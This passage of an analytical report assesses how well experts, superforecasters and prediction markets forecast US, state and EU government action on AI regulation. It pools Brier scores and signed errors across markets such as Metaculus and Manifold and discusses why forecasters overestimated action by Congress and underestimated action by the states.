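The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids most of these problems. Each month it surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, about a third of whom work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts answer detailed questions and give probabilities, which the institute will score.

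None of the panel's questions on AI policy is known to have resolved. The panel started in June 2025, and its early surveys mostly concerned technology and its effects, such as how much electricity AI will use and how many working hours it will assist. The fourth survey covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

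The panel's clearest question on regulation was in the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters, who also take part in the surveys, gave the same 50% chance by 2030.

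Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute left the question open because it covered only restrictions on release, and Anthropic had already released the models. Under slightly wider criteria, the question would have resolved "yes" almost at once, and the 25% forecast for 2028 would have had a Brier score of 0.56.

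Panel members who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also cited enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Members who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint by companies made government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The American directive gave some support to both views, because the government acted very soon and restricted access to models that were already on the market.

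The AI Pathways workshop had also asked about export controls on AI models, but it defined them as a ban on releasing powerful models openly. The two groups of experts considered how Washington might restrict advanced models three years apart, and neither group's question covered the method Washington used in its 2026 directive.

### Experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the largest set of resolved questions for comparing experts with skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people between June and October 2022, some with expertise in threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and others with strong forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

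None of the 38 questions seems to have concerned government action on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists their subjects as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. The results are therefore indirect evidence about the accuracy of policy forecasts.

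Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Subject knowledge and forecasting skill both seem to help, by about the same amount.

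Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but their accuracy differed consistently on particular subjects. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. One of those outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

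Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did on both AI and carbon capture. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, but less accurate on carbon capture, which did not. If experts on AI policy also expect more change, they will look better than professional forecasters in years when governments act and worse in other years.

Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Many questions about AI laws are similar. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak.

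The no-change rule for AI policy gives every new government action a probability of zero. On the AI Pathways workshop's five forecasts about US policy, the rule would have an average Brier score of 0.20, if the reporting duty counts as a "yes" and the three forecasts for 2027 end in "no". The workshop would score somewhat better, at 0.15, but only because it gave the reporting duty a 15% chance instead of zero. On the other four forecasts, it would do slightly worse than the rule.

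Success with technical forecasts may not carry over to politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that well-known AI forecasters built their reputations on predicting what the technology would do, often by taking trends seriously when others thought the results absurd. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of whose political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed.

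That is only one essay, and people remember it because its technical predictions were so good, so its political predictions were likely to look worse by comparison. Still, the explanation is plausible. The computing power used in training grew fairly steadily for years, and a forecaster could assume the trend would continue. There was no similar trend from which to predict Newsom's veto or Britain's refusal to sign the declaration in Paris.

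### A government-led AI project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is one of the few studies to compare policy experts and professional forecasters directly on a question about government action. In a three-hour workshop, five experts on US AI policy and six professional forecasters estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the US built such a system by 2035. The experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%.

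For the answer to be "yes", the government would have to decide when training started and stopped, and also acquire the finished model. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it at any time, that would be far stricter than any AI rule the US adopted between 2023 and 2025, but it would still count as a "no" unless the government also took possession of the model. Someone who expected heavy regulation of private companies could therefore give a low answer. The experts expected more government involvement of one particular kind, which isn't quite the same as expecting more regulation.

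The organisers gave everyone the same historical data on 35 American innovations. The government had led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies such as the computer, and 78% of very large projects. Much of the disagreement could come from different views on which of these groups is most relevant. The forecasters' average is close to the 23% for past AI developments, and the experts' average equals the 40% for general-purpose technologies. The discussion of Newsom's veto rate involved the same problem of choosing which past cases to use for comparison.

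Participants also disagreed about the politics. Some argued that military competition with China might push the government to start a project, and that the government had led many ambitious projects before. Others pointed to tight budgets, a preference for private enterprise and the possibility that AI would advance too quickly for officials to respond. Discussion changed few minds, and participants' first answers predicted about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

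A 12-point gap between groups this small is weak evidence of a general difference. If one expert had said 30% instead of 90%, the experts' average would have fallen to the forecasters' 28%. The participants were also very unsure of their own answers. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, which easily includes both averages. On the panel's question about restricting AI releases, which much larger groups answered, experts and superforecasters both gave 50%.

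The gap runs in the same direction as the one in the tournament, where experts expected faster change. It is therefore reasonable to guess that policy experts lean towards expecting government action, perhaps because they work with people who are trying to bring it about. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on what governments do, and this question may not resolve until 2035. If nobody in the US builds such a system by then, the question won't count.

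Even if the question were resolved, one outcome would be weak evidence of which group forecast better, because their forecasts are so close. If the government leads the project, the experts' average forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the forecasters' gets 0.52. If a private company gets there first, the scores are 0.16 and 0.08. The experts gave a government-led project 1.4 times the probability that the forecasters did, and the forecasters gave the alternative 1.2 times the probability that the experts did.

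## Did forecasters expect too much government action or too little?

Overall, forecasters expected almost exactly as much government action as occurred. Across 33 scored forecasts, they gave government action an average probability of 37%, and governments acted in 36% of cases. But forecasters expected too much from Congress and the White House and too little from state governments, and the two errors cancelled out.

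### The pooled record

The table below has one row for each site or person that forecast a question. It covers only questions about what a government would do and that have a clear answer on a plain reading. This excludes questions about company pledges and politicians' remarks, as well as the closure of the US AI Safety Institute, on which judges disagreed. Questions about removing regulation count in reverse, as before.

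The probability on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (dschwarz, 2023) fell from 56% in December 2024 to 10% in October 2025. The answer was most likely "no", because Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only enacted law. Metaculus' *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* was about the chips used to train AI, and Manifold copied the question under the same title. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* covered laws that impose safety requirements on AI models.

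The fourth is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls on advanced*, which covered AI chips, cloud computing and model weights. One participant's page, saved in December 2025, shows the crowd at 10%, down 45 points since 9 May, which implies about 55% then. The crowd finished at 5%, and the United States introduced no new controls of the kind described that year.

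"First" is the earliest surviving probability, which for a few questions is also the final one. "Last" is the latest probability before the decision or deadline.

| Question | Source | Outcome | First | Brier | Signed error | Last | Brier | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU steps** | | | | | | | | |
| Parliament's mandate by 16 June 2023 | Metaculus | Yes | 62%, Jun 2023 | 0.14 | −0.38 | – | – | – |
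| AI Act passes before the 2024 elections | Zenner | Yes | 50%, Nov 2023 | 0.25 | −0.50 | – | – | – |
| Act regulates foundation models | Metaculus | Yes | 99%, Jul 2024 | 0.00 | −0.01 | – | – | – |
| Act published before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | No | At least 49%, whole period | 0.49 | +0.49 | 16%, May 2024 | 0.03 | +0.16 |
| **State statutes** | | | | | | | | |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Polymarket | No | 46%, 17 Sep 2024 | 0.21 | +0.46 | 20%, same day | 0.04 | +0.20 |
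| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | No | 26%, Sep 2024 | 0.07 | +0.26 | – | – | – |
| SB 942 becomes law | Manifold | Yes | 61%, Sep 2024 | 0.15 | −0.39 | – | – | – |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | Yes | 51%, Jan 2025 | 0.24 | −0.49 | 52%, Aug 2025 | 0.23 | −0.48 |
| SB 53 becomes law by the end of September | Ball | Yes | 75%, Sep 2025 | 0.06 | −0.25 | – | – | – |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | Yes | 25%, Jan 2025 | 0.56 | −0.75 | 63%, Aug 2025 | 0.14 | −0.37 |
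| RAISE becomes law by 1 January 2026 | Manifold | Yes | 63%, Aug 2025 | 0.14 | −0.37 | 43%, Dec 2025 | 0.32 | −0.57 |
| Hochul signs RAISE in 2025 | Manifold | Yes | 60%, Oct 2025 | 0.16 | −0.40 | 49%, Dec 2025 | 0.26 | −0.51 |
| RAISE becomes law before 7 February 2026 | Good Judgment Open | Yes | 31%, late 2025 | 0.48 | −0.69 | 59%, a day later | 0.17 | −0.41 |
| **Federal statutes** | | | | | | | | |
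| Major AI law by 10 January 2025 | Hammond's break-even | No | 67%, Aug 2023 | 0.44 | +0.67 | – | – | – |
| Major AI law by 10 January 2025 | Manifold | No | 8%, Dec 2024 | 0.01 | +0.08 | – | – | – |
| Law that slows AI progress before 2026 | Manifold | No | 18%, Dec 2024 | 0.03 | +0.18 | – | – | – |
| AI cybersecurity law before 2026 | dschwarz on Metaculus | No | 56%, Dec 2024 | 0.31 | +0.56 | 10%, Oct 2025 | 0.01 | +0.10 |
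| Pornographic deepfake restrictions before 2027 | Manifold | Yes | 75%, Apr 2025 | 0.06 | −0.25 | – | – | – |
| AI safety law in force before 2026 | Manifold | No | 34%, Apr 2025 | 0.12 | +0.34 | – | – | – |
| Substantive AI law before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | No | 4%, May 2025 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 1%, Dec 2025 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Federal AI regulation bill before 2026 | Metaculus | No | 5%, Aug 2025 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 1%, Nov 2025 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
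| **Executive acts, or either route** | | | | | | | | |
| US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | AI Pathways | Yes | 15%, spring 2023 | 0.72 | −0.85 | – | – | – |
| US limits training runs by 2025 | AI Pathways | No | 10%, spring 2023 | 0.01 | +0.10 | – | – | – |
| US restricts large training runs by January 2025 | Manifold | No | 5%, Dec 2024 | 0.00 | +0.05 | – | – | – |
| New federal AI agency by the end of 2024 | Manifold | No | 13%, Sep 2024 | 0.02 | +0.13 | 13%, Dec 2024 | 0.02 | +0.13 |
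| US regulates AI development by the end of 2025 | Manifold | No | 45%, Sep 2024 | 0.20 | +0.45 | 15%, Oct 2025 | 0.02 | +0.15 |
| US or California licences before 2026 | Metaculus | No | 14%, Nov 2024 | 0.02 | +0.14 | 0.1%, Nov 2025 | 0.00 | +0.00 |
| US or California licences before 2026 | Manifold | No | 24%, Sep 2024 | 0.06 | +0.24 | 21%, Jun 2025 | 0.04 | +0.21 |
| GPU purchasers report usage before 2026 | Metaculus | No | 21%, Dec 2024 | 0.04 | +0.21 | – | – | – |
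| GPU purchasers report usage before 2026 | Manifold | No | 18%, Jul 2025 | 0.03 | +0.18 | 3%, Dec 2025 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Biden's order survives unamended (reversed) | Metaculus | No | 11.5%, final | 0.01 | +0.12 | – | – | – |
| Model reporting duties remain at the end of 2025 | Metaculus | No | 15%, Nov 2025 | 0.02 | +0.15 | – | – | – |
| New AI export controls in 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | No | 55%, May 2025 | 0.30 | +0.55 | 5%, Dec 2025 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

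The first figures for Good Judgment Open's publication question are minimum averages over the whole time the question was open, calculated from its leaderboard, so squaring the 49% does not give the Brier score. The table includes no forecasts of international commitments because no probabilities from before any of the summits survive.

Some decisions appear in more than one row. For example, four rows are about New York's law. Combining the rows for each decision leaves 20 separate events, and the last column of the next table gives each event equal weight. All figures in that table use the first forecasts.

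| Kind | Forecasts | Events | Average forecast | Share that happened | Average Brier score | Average signed error | Signed error by event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU steps | 4 | 4 | 65% | 75% | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| State statutes | 9 | 4 | 49% | 78% | 0.23 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Federal statutes | 8 | 4 | 33% | 13% | 0.12 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Executive acts, or either route | 12 | 8 | 21% | 8% | 0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
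| All | 33 | 20 | 37% | 36% | 0.16 | +0.00 | +0.02 |

Forecasters were mostly right about which governments were likely to act, giving the EU and the states higher probabilities than Congress and the executive, but they underestimated the gap. The average forecast was 32 points higher for the EU than for Congress, while the actual difference was 62 points. A company using these forecasts would have prepared too much for federal rules and too little for state laws.

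### Early and final forecasts

Sixteen rows have both a first and a last forecast. Their average Brier score improved a lot, from 0.20 for the first forecasts to 0.08 for the last. The average signed error went from +0.04 to −0.08, which suggests that people expected slightly too much action in their first forecasts and slightly too little in their last.

The overall average error went from positive to negative because forecasts improved more on questions that ended in "no" than on those that ended in "yes". When a government does nothing, the chance that it will act before the deadline falls week by week, and forecasts can get close to zero before the deadline. On the 11 questions that ended in "no", the average error fell from +0.30 to +0.10. A "yes" usually comes all at once, with a signature, so even the last forecast before it can be far from 100%. On the five questions that ended in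 "yes", the average error only went from −0.54 to −0.47.

All five were about laws in California and New York, and two of the New York markets became less accurate shortly before Hochul signed. The size of the effect may therefore be unusual. But in any set of questions with deadlines, over-prediction is harder to see in the final forecasts than under-prediction.

### Five possible explanations

If forecasters were mostly wrong about dates, many of the events they overestimated should have happened soon after the deadline. Only the AI Act's publication clearly did. Counting it as a "yes" would change the average error by event from +0.02 to −0.03, and also counting SB 53 as a late SB 1047 would change it to −0.08. None of the other ten events is known to have happened within a few months of its deadline.

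Metaculus forecasters seem to have expected the cybersecurity law to pass eventually. When they gave it a 10% chance of passing before 2026, they gave a similar question with a 2030 deadline an 85% chance. If Congress passes such a law in 2027, the 56% forecast from December 2024 will look more like a mistake about timing than about whether Congress would act.

Approaching deadlines also explain why the forecasts fell. If 56% was right in December 2024 and the monthly chance of a cybersecurity law stayed constant, the probability should have fallen to about 26% by mid-August and 15% by mid-October. The forecast was 20% in Metaculus' August copy and 10% in its October copy. A new version of the question opened on 31 October, and Metaculus' forecast for it was 15%, again close to what the remaining time implied. For export controls, the passage of time alone would have lowered RAND's 55% to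 about 7% by 11 December, when the crowd was still at 10%. Forecasters could therefore have achieved much of the improvement in these scores without any new insight into politics.

The excitement about AI in 2023 doesn't seem to have made forecasts too high. Of the six first forecasts from that year, three were too high and three were too low, with an average signed error of −0.08. But the most relevant evidence is missing, because the first forecasts haven't survived for Metaculus's questions on licences and cybersecurity, which opened in May and June 2023. The 56% on cybersecurity could be left over from that period, since 57 people had forecast by December 2024 and the probability fell as another 49 joined by October 2025.

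After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the first forecasts on all six questions about state laws were too low, by 0.49 on average. Manifold's prices for federal regulation of AI development and for licences each fell by only two points over the next few months, which suggests that the veto didn't make traders more cautious about AI regulation in general. It may have made them more cautious only about state laws, or their caution may have had nothing to do with the veto.

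Loose wording affected prices more than either event did. On one saved page, Manifold's traders gave a 70% chance that AI would "get regulated" between the presidential election and the end of 2025, and an 18% chance of legislation before 2026 that would substantially slow US AI progress. The two forecasts are compatible, because almost any rule could count as AI getting regulated. But quoting the 70% as the chance of AI regulation gives a very different impression from quoting the 18%.

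Vague questions produced errors in both directions. The market on whether the US would "regulate AI development" was too high by 45 points because its resolution rules were much stricter than its title suggested. Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency to oversee*, at 32% in September 2024, resolved "yes" even though the EU's AI Office isn't a separate agency. The pool excludes that market's error of −0.68 because the resolution reflects how the creator interpreted "agency", not what the EU did.

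Prices in markets with few traders can get stuck near 50%, which would overstate the chances of unlikely events and understate those of likely ones. The four traders on the national safety law market also gave inconsistent prices. They put a law before 2029 at 69% and before 2030 at 66%, although the second period includes the first. They gave 71% to a law before 2031 and 34% to a later one or none, which should add up to 100% but total 105%. Their 34% for a law before 2026 was far above RAND's 4% a few weeks later.

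Thin markets don't explain all of the pool's errors. For acts that didn't happen, Manifold's average first price was 21%, compared with 29% for all other sources. For acts that did happen, it was 56%, compared with 55% elsewhere. Some of the largest over-predictions came from crowds of dozens on Metaculus, RAND's site and Good Judgment Open. Larger crowds may have done worse partly because the first forecasts that survive from them were on harder questions.

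No single explanation fits well. Deadlines explain the final forecasts on questions that resolved "no", and question wording explains some of the largest individual errors. The simplest explanation for the rest is that forecasters knew Congress was less likely to act than state governments but underestimated the difference.

### How little 20 events can prove

Suppose forecasters give each of 20 independent questions a 30% chance, and those probabilities are exactly right. The share that resolves "yes" will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points. A share within roughly 20 points of the average forecast is therefore compatible with perfect judgment. The measured lean of 2 points is not evidence of a small bias, and it doesn't rule out a bias of 10 points in either direction.

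The differences between kinds of government are larger but rest on fewer events. With four events, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 23 points, about the size of the errors for Congress and for the states. Those two errors are 45 points apart, about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such errors. This is suggestive, but a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six.

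Even 20 is probably too high, because the 2024 election affected most of the federal questions at once, and a single Congress with little interest in AI rules decided several of them. With only 12 independent questions, the standard deviation would rise to 13 points. Detecting a lean of 5 points with reasonable confidence would take about 340. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about single forecasts, noting that telling a good 70% from a poor 60% takes outcomes from many questions.

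### Which questions people ask

People write questions about proposals that are already in the news, and most such proposals fail. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions on many subjects from news articles and company forecasts, and 29% resolved "yes", compared with about 30% of human-written questions on Metaculus. Someone who answered 30% to every row in the pool would have a Brier score of 0.24, so the forecasters, who scored 0.16, had some knowledge of AI politics.

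A low "yes" rate doesn't create a bias by itself, because forecasters can take it into account, but it leaves more room to forecast too high than too low. If a licensing law has a true chance of 2%, a forecast can be at most 2 points too low but can easily be 20 points too high. The opposite holds for a routine bill with a true chance of 95%. A record full of bold proposals will therefore tend to show over-prediction, even if the same forecasters would underestimate ordinary bills.

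The overall average error depends on how many ordinary bills people happened to ask about, and adding more would change the result. Newsom signed about 16 AI bills in 2024 besides SB 942, and hardly anyone bet on them. If forecasters had given each an 82% chance of being signed, in line with his usual veto rate, the average error over all 36 events would be −0.07.

The record also lacks surprise decisions, because question writers can't ask about an executive order that nobody expects. It therefore contains few cases in which forecasters could have underestimated a president. Annulments remove more cases. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues, including the one written on the assumption that Biden's reporting system would survive.

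### Forecasts on other AI subjects

Forecasts about AI technology show a similar pattern of small overall bias and larger biases by subject. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no overall bias. However, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Its author suggested that AI's real-world effects may lag behind its test results, but doubted that some of the measures were relevant.

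In a 2023 review of its own AI record, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for the Community Prediction on 64 yes/no questions. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. The review covered laws and export bans as well as technology, and averaged scores over the time each question was open.

The first forecasts on the 16 questions with two readings scored 0.20, close to Metaculus' figure. This doesn't mean policy is as hard to forecast as technology, because the questions differ in difficulty and a single early reading isn't the same as an average over time. Such scores are also noisy. In Metaculus' simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

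People might expect too much regulation because they overestimate public concern. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 respondents made forecasts for 2025. They were mostly right about benchmarks, and they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

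Legislators have less reason to act on an issue that few voters put first. Someone who expected rapid AI progress to alarm the public could have been right about the progress but too confident that Congress would act. The survey had no questions about laws, so we can't tell from it whether its respondents made this mistake. State legislators, however, passed AI laws without that kind of public alarm.

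### What a lean would mean for estimates of AI risk

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI often include an assumption about how governments will react. In November 2023, shortly after the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order on AI, participants in an online discussion noticed that Metaculus' risk forecasts hadn't visibly fallen. They suggested that forecasters might have already accounted for government action, that they might be slow to update, or that more pessimistic people might have since joined.

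A forecaster's estimate of risk changes less when governments adopt rules that the forecaster already expected. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without binding rules and 4% with them. A forecaster who thinks such rules have an 80% chance of being adopted puts the risk at 5.2% (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10). If governments then adopt the rules, the estimate falls by only 1.2 points, to 4%. For a forecaster who had given the rules a 20% chance, it falls by 4.8 points, from 8.8%. A flat chart could therefore mean that forecasters had expected the news, or that they thought institutes without legal powers and an order based on reporting duties would do little to reduce the risk.

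In the same example, a forecaster who gives binding rules a 50% chance when the right figure is 30% will put the risk at 7% instead of 8.2%. That 20-point error is about the size of the average over-prediction for federal statutes. The errors on strong rules matter more for risk estimates than the average error of zero across all 33 forecasts, because a law on deepfakes or a vote on a negotiating mandate does little to prevent a catastrophe. Forecasters overestimated the chances of licences, limits on training and federal safety laws, so a risk estimate that relied on their numbers would be slightly too low.

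The error might disappear in the situations that matter most, because governments could do nothing for years and then act quickly after a serious accident, as the AI Pathways participants expected. The record can't test this, since it has no forecasts with a clear outcome about what governments do after such an accident. The uncertainty about governments' role is also much larger than any lean found here, as the 50-point confidence interval in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* shows.

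### Questions about 2026 and later

The next large addition to the record will be Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. In July its 820 forecasters put the probability at 21%. According to the criteria quoted in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the question resolves yes only if the government imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private AI developer or deployer. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capabilities, so rules for one application, such as companion chatbots, don't count.

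Around June 2026, President Trump signed an AI executive order with a 30-day review period. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dean Ball calling it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration. But the Metaculus page lists the "watered down" order as a reason for a lower probability, and the question was still open in July, so the order evidently hadn't settled it.

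No ruling is known as of early December 2026. The July forecast of 21% implies about 4% now, if nothing has happened since July and the monthly chance stayed the same. The July forecast will score 0.04 if the answer is "no" and 0.62 if it is "yes".

Manifold's version of the question resolves according to Metaculus' ruling, so it is a good test of thin markets. It was at 37% in January, when only three people had traded, and at 26% in May, when 34 had. Prices on two related questions were higher than that. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a Kalshi contract at 32% in March, with criteria that include limits on particular uses of AI. In June, seven traders on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* gave a 35% chance to a law or final agency rule on the most capable models, though an executive order alone wouldn't count.

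Metaculus' forecast that the US would mandate federal safety checks for AI models by 20 January 2029 fell from 35% in August 2025 to 25% in November. If the US does mandate them by then, the August forecast will have a Brier score of 0.42 and a signed error of −0.65. If it doesn't, the Brier score will be 0.12 and the signed error +0.35.

Manifold's traders were much more confident a year earlier. In September 2024 they gave an 82% chance to testing and evaluation requirements for frontier models by 2028, and a later page showed a 50% chance of a federal licence for developing such models by 2028. If neither happens, adding the two to the 20 events would raise the average signed error from +0.02 to +0.08.
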